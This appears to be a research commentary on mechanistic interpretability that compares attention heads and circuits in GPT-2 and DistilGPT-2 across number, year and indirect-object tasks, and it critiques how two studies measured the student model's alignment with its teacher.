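On the number task, the matched heads have the same head number within their layers. GPT-2's head 4.4 corresponds to DistilGPT-2's 2.4, 7.11 to 3.11, and 9.1 to 4.1. In each pair, DistilGPT-2's block also started as a copy of GPT-2's block. If the matching had picked heads at random within the right layers, the chance of all three keeping their head numbers would be 1 in 1,728. The simplest explanation is that training preserved these heads.

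This also changes how we should interpret the years task. A prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should be completed with a two-digit number above 32. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the total probability each model gave to endings that make the second year later than the first. It averaged 0.855 in GPT-2 and 0.750 in DistilGPT-2. Accuracy was 94.0 percent for GPT-2 and 87.3 percent for DistilGPT-2.

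Direct logit attribution placed the largest contribution at layer 9 in GPT-2 and at layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. The attention patterns of heads 9.1 and 4.1, the same pair as on the number task, had an average correlation of 0.945. Head 4.1 started as a copy of head 9.1, so training didn't have to move anything, although Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the match as active remapping of the teacher's head into the student. The correlation also may not be unusual, because matched heads seem to resemble each other commonly. On ordinary stories, the cosine similarity between attention patterns averaged 0.894 over all heads in their proportional layer pairs, though cosine similarity and correlation are different measures.

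They also patched two earlier heads, 0.1 and 1.5, which they say encode the first year. Head 1.5 had a normalised effect of 0.557 in GPT-2 and 0.465 in DistilGPT-2, and they take this as a sign that the early part of the mechanism survived. However, DistilGPT-2's head 1.5 started as a copy of GPT-2's head 2.5, because Hugging Face did not copy GPT-2's block 1. Either training gave the head a new role, or patching many early heads would have a similar effect. Scores for other heads in the same layer would help decide between these explanations.

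The copying may also explain why DistilGPT-2 lacks two parts of GPT-2. Haskins and Adams found no counterpart to head 1.5, which encodes the previous number in the sequence, or to the feed-forward network at layer 8, which pushes GPT-2 toward repeating the last number. Blocks 1 and 8 are both among the six that Hugging Face did not copy, so the student started without either part and its training would have had to build replacements. Haskins and Adams suggest instead that distillation removed the head because it was not very important and the feed-forward network because it was counterproductive.

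Training did change some of the copied heads. Haskins and Adams passed the successor heads' outputs through the unembedding and checked which numbers were among the top five tokens. For GPT-2's head 9.1, the top five included the correct next number in 87.4 percent of cases and the last number in the prompt in 59.3 percent. For DistilGPT-2's head 4.1, which started with the same weights, the figures were 96.6 and 3.6 percent, so it is much more specialised.

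Distillation may also have merged some of GPT-2's layers. The feed-forward network at DistilGPT-2's layer 4 had a similarity of 0.634 to GPT-2's at layer 9 and 0.687 to the one at layer 10. Haskins and Adams conclude that it combines the work of both. Block 10 was not copied into DistilGPT-2, so inheritance alone doesn't explain the similarity to layer 10. The evidence for merging would be stronger if GPT-2's networks at layers 9 and 10 were less similar to each other than to DistilGPT-2's layer 4 network.

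A student head didn't necessarily inherit its role from the teacher head it resembles. In the BERT pair, Haskins and Adams matched BERT's head 4.2 with DistilBERT's head 1.9, even though the published script would have copied block 4 into the student's block 2. They describe the BERT heads as noisier and less specialised, so the match may be less reliable, but a different head may also have learned the role.

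### Choosing between two names

The two studies agree about behaviour on the indirect object task, where the model should answer "Mary" and not the repeated name, "John". Both used the logit difference between the two names, which is negative when a model prefers the repeated one:

| Test | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Haskins and Adams, 100 prompts | 3.26 | −0.29 |
| Haskins and Adams, 500 prompts | 3.16 | −0.54 |
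| Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 1,000 prompts | 2.94 | −0.47 |

For the 500 prompts, Haskins and Adams report that the two models' scores average 1.31, with GPT-2 scoring 3.70 higher than DistilGPT-2. GPT-2's score is therefore 3.16 and DistilGPT-2's is −0.54.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka report accuracies of 94.8 percent for GPT-2 and 35.2 percent for DistilGPT-2. Guessing would give 50 percent, so DistilGPT-2 picks the repeated name more often than chance. They suggest, without testing it, that the model may favour names that appear more often. Repeating "Mary" elsewhere in the prompt would be an easy way to test this.

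Despite this agreement, Haskins and Adams give the pair an alignment score of 0.918 out of 1 on the task, while Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe a complete collapse of the mechanism. The alignment score matches each of GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward networks with the most similar one in DistilGPT-2, then computes

A = average of S · (1 − |I_teacher − I_student|)

S is the similarity of the two parts' activations. I is a part's influence, which is how much the logit difference falls when that part is removed, divided by the largest such fall in the same model. Neither term depends on whether the model gets the task right, so DistilGPT-2's most influential part has an influence of 1 even when the model prefers the wrong name.

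Parts that do almost nothing in either model also raise the score. Suppose ten of GPT-2's 156 parts have an influence of 1, and their matches in the student have none. The other 146 have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95. The ten important parts add nothing to the average, but A is still 0.89. A student could therefore lose everything that matters for a task and still appear closely aligned with its teacher.

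Haskins and Adams's own results show that a high alignment score is weak evidence of good performance. When they replaced numerals with number words, such as "four" and "five", the average logit difference was 3.81 for GPT-2 and −1.64 for DistilGPT-2. On average, the student gave the last number a higher logit than the correct answer, yet the alignment score was 0.940. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student and have different architectures, scored 0.765 on the numeral task. The score can also vary within a task by more than it differs between tasks. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.945 on the numeral task with 384 examples but 0.865 in a sensitivity test with 100.

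"Collapse" is a better description of the behaviour, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka's account of the mechanism also has a problem. They list 26 GPT-2 heads for the task and treat the 19 in layers 6 to 11 as missing from DistilGPT-2, because it has no layers with those numbers. But Hugging Face copied GPT-2's blocks 7, 9 and 11 into the student, so it started with 15 of the 26 heads, including the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which became 4.6 and 4.9. Because the copied blocks were renumbered, most of the heads they patched in DistilGPT-2 did not correspond to the GPT-2 heads on their list. DistilGPT-2's head 5.5, for instance, started as a copy of GPT-2's 11.5.

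They also searched for student heads that took over the name movers' role. For each GPT-2 name mover, they looked for the best match among the 20 DistilGPT-2 components with the highest attribution scores. Every match was in layer 0 or 1, and none attended to the correct name more than to the repeated one. Limiting the search to those 20 components may have excluded the inherited heads, especially if they no longer promoted the right name. Haskins and Adams matched GPT-2's name mover 9.9 with DistilGPT-2's head 5.2 and found a similar pattern with much less attention to the correct name. Head 5.2 started as GPT-2's 11.2, which Faumi and Sumanathilaka also class as a name mover. So the student seems to have kept a weak version of at least one of GPT-2's name movers.

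The copied blocks suggest a reason for the failure. In GPT-2, induction heads help detect the repeated name and pass this information to heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers. Of the five induction heads on Faumi and Sumanathilaka's list, only 7.2 and 7.10 were copied, both into DistilGPT-2's layer 3. The only copied heads that steer the name movers, 7.3 and 7.9, are also in layer 3. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so 7.3 and 7.9 can't use the induction heads' output.

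Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose instead that the mechanism was too deep to fit into six layers. A second student, copied from GPT-2's blocks 0, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 11, could test both explanations. It would start with an induction head, a steering head and a name mover in separate layers and in the right order. If it solved the task after the same training, six layers would be enough.

### From the student's rankings to the teacher's

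DistilGPT-2's rankings are most useful for deciding where to look in GPT-2. A number that emerges at DistilGPT-2's layer 4 is a reason to check GPT-2's layers 9 and 10. DistilGPT-2 has nothing between its layers 4 and 5 to match a change at GPT-2's layer 10, so the correspondence can't be exact. Similarly, " are" overtaking " is" at DistilGPT-2's last layer suggests checking GPT-2's last two layers, but the same change could happen earlier in GPT-2.

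Inferring GPT-2's predictions from DistilGPT-2's is much riskier. DistilGPT-2 ranked "John" above "Mary" and repeated a number word, but its teacher, GPT-2, did neither. DistilGPT-2 also performed worse outside these tasks. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 49.33 without further training, about 49 percent higher than GPT-2's.

Bias can also change during distillation, which matters for Alammar's rankings of pronouns after different professions. Hugging Face's model card cites conflicting results. Xu and Hu found less toxicity and bias in distilled versions of GPT-2 than in GPT-2 itself, while *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* found greater gender disparities in DistilGPT-2. A pronoun ranking from DistilGPT-2 therefore isn't evidence for or against the same bias in GPT-2.

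A researcher can test this by running the same prompts through both models and comparing each of DistilGPT-2's layers with the GPT-2 layer it started from. Reading GPT-2's other six layers is also useful, because a token may reach the top rank in a layer that DistilGPT-2 never received.
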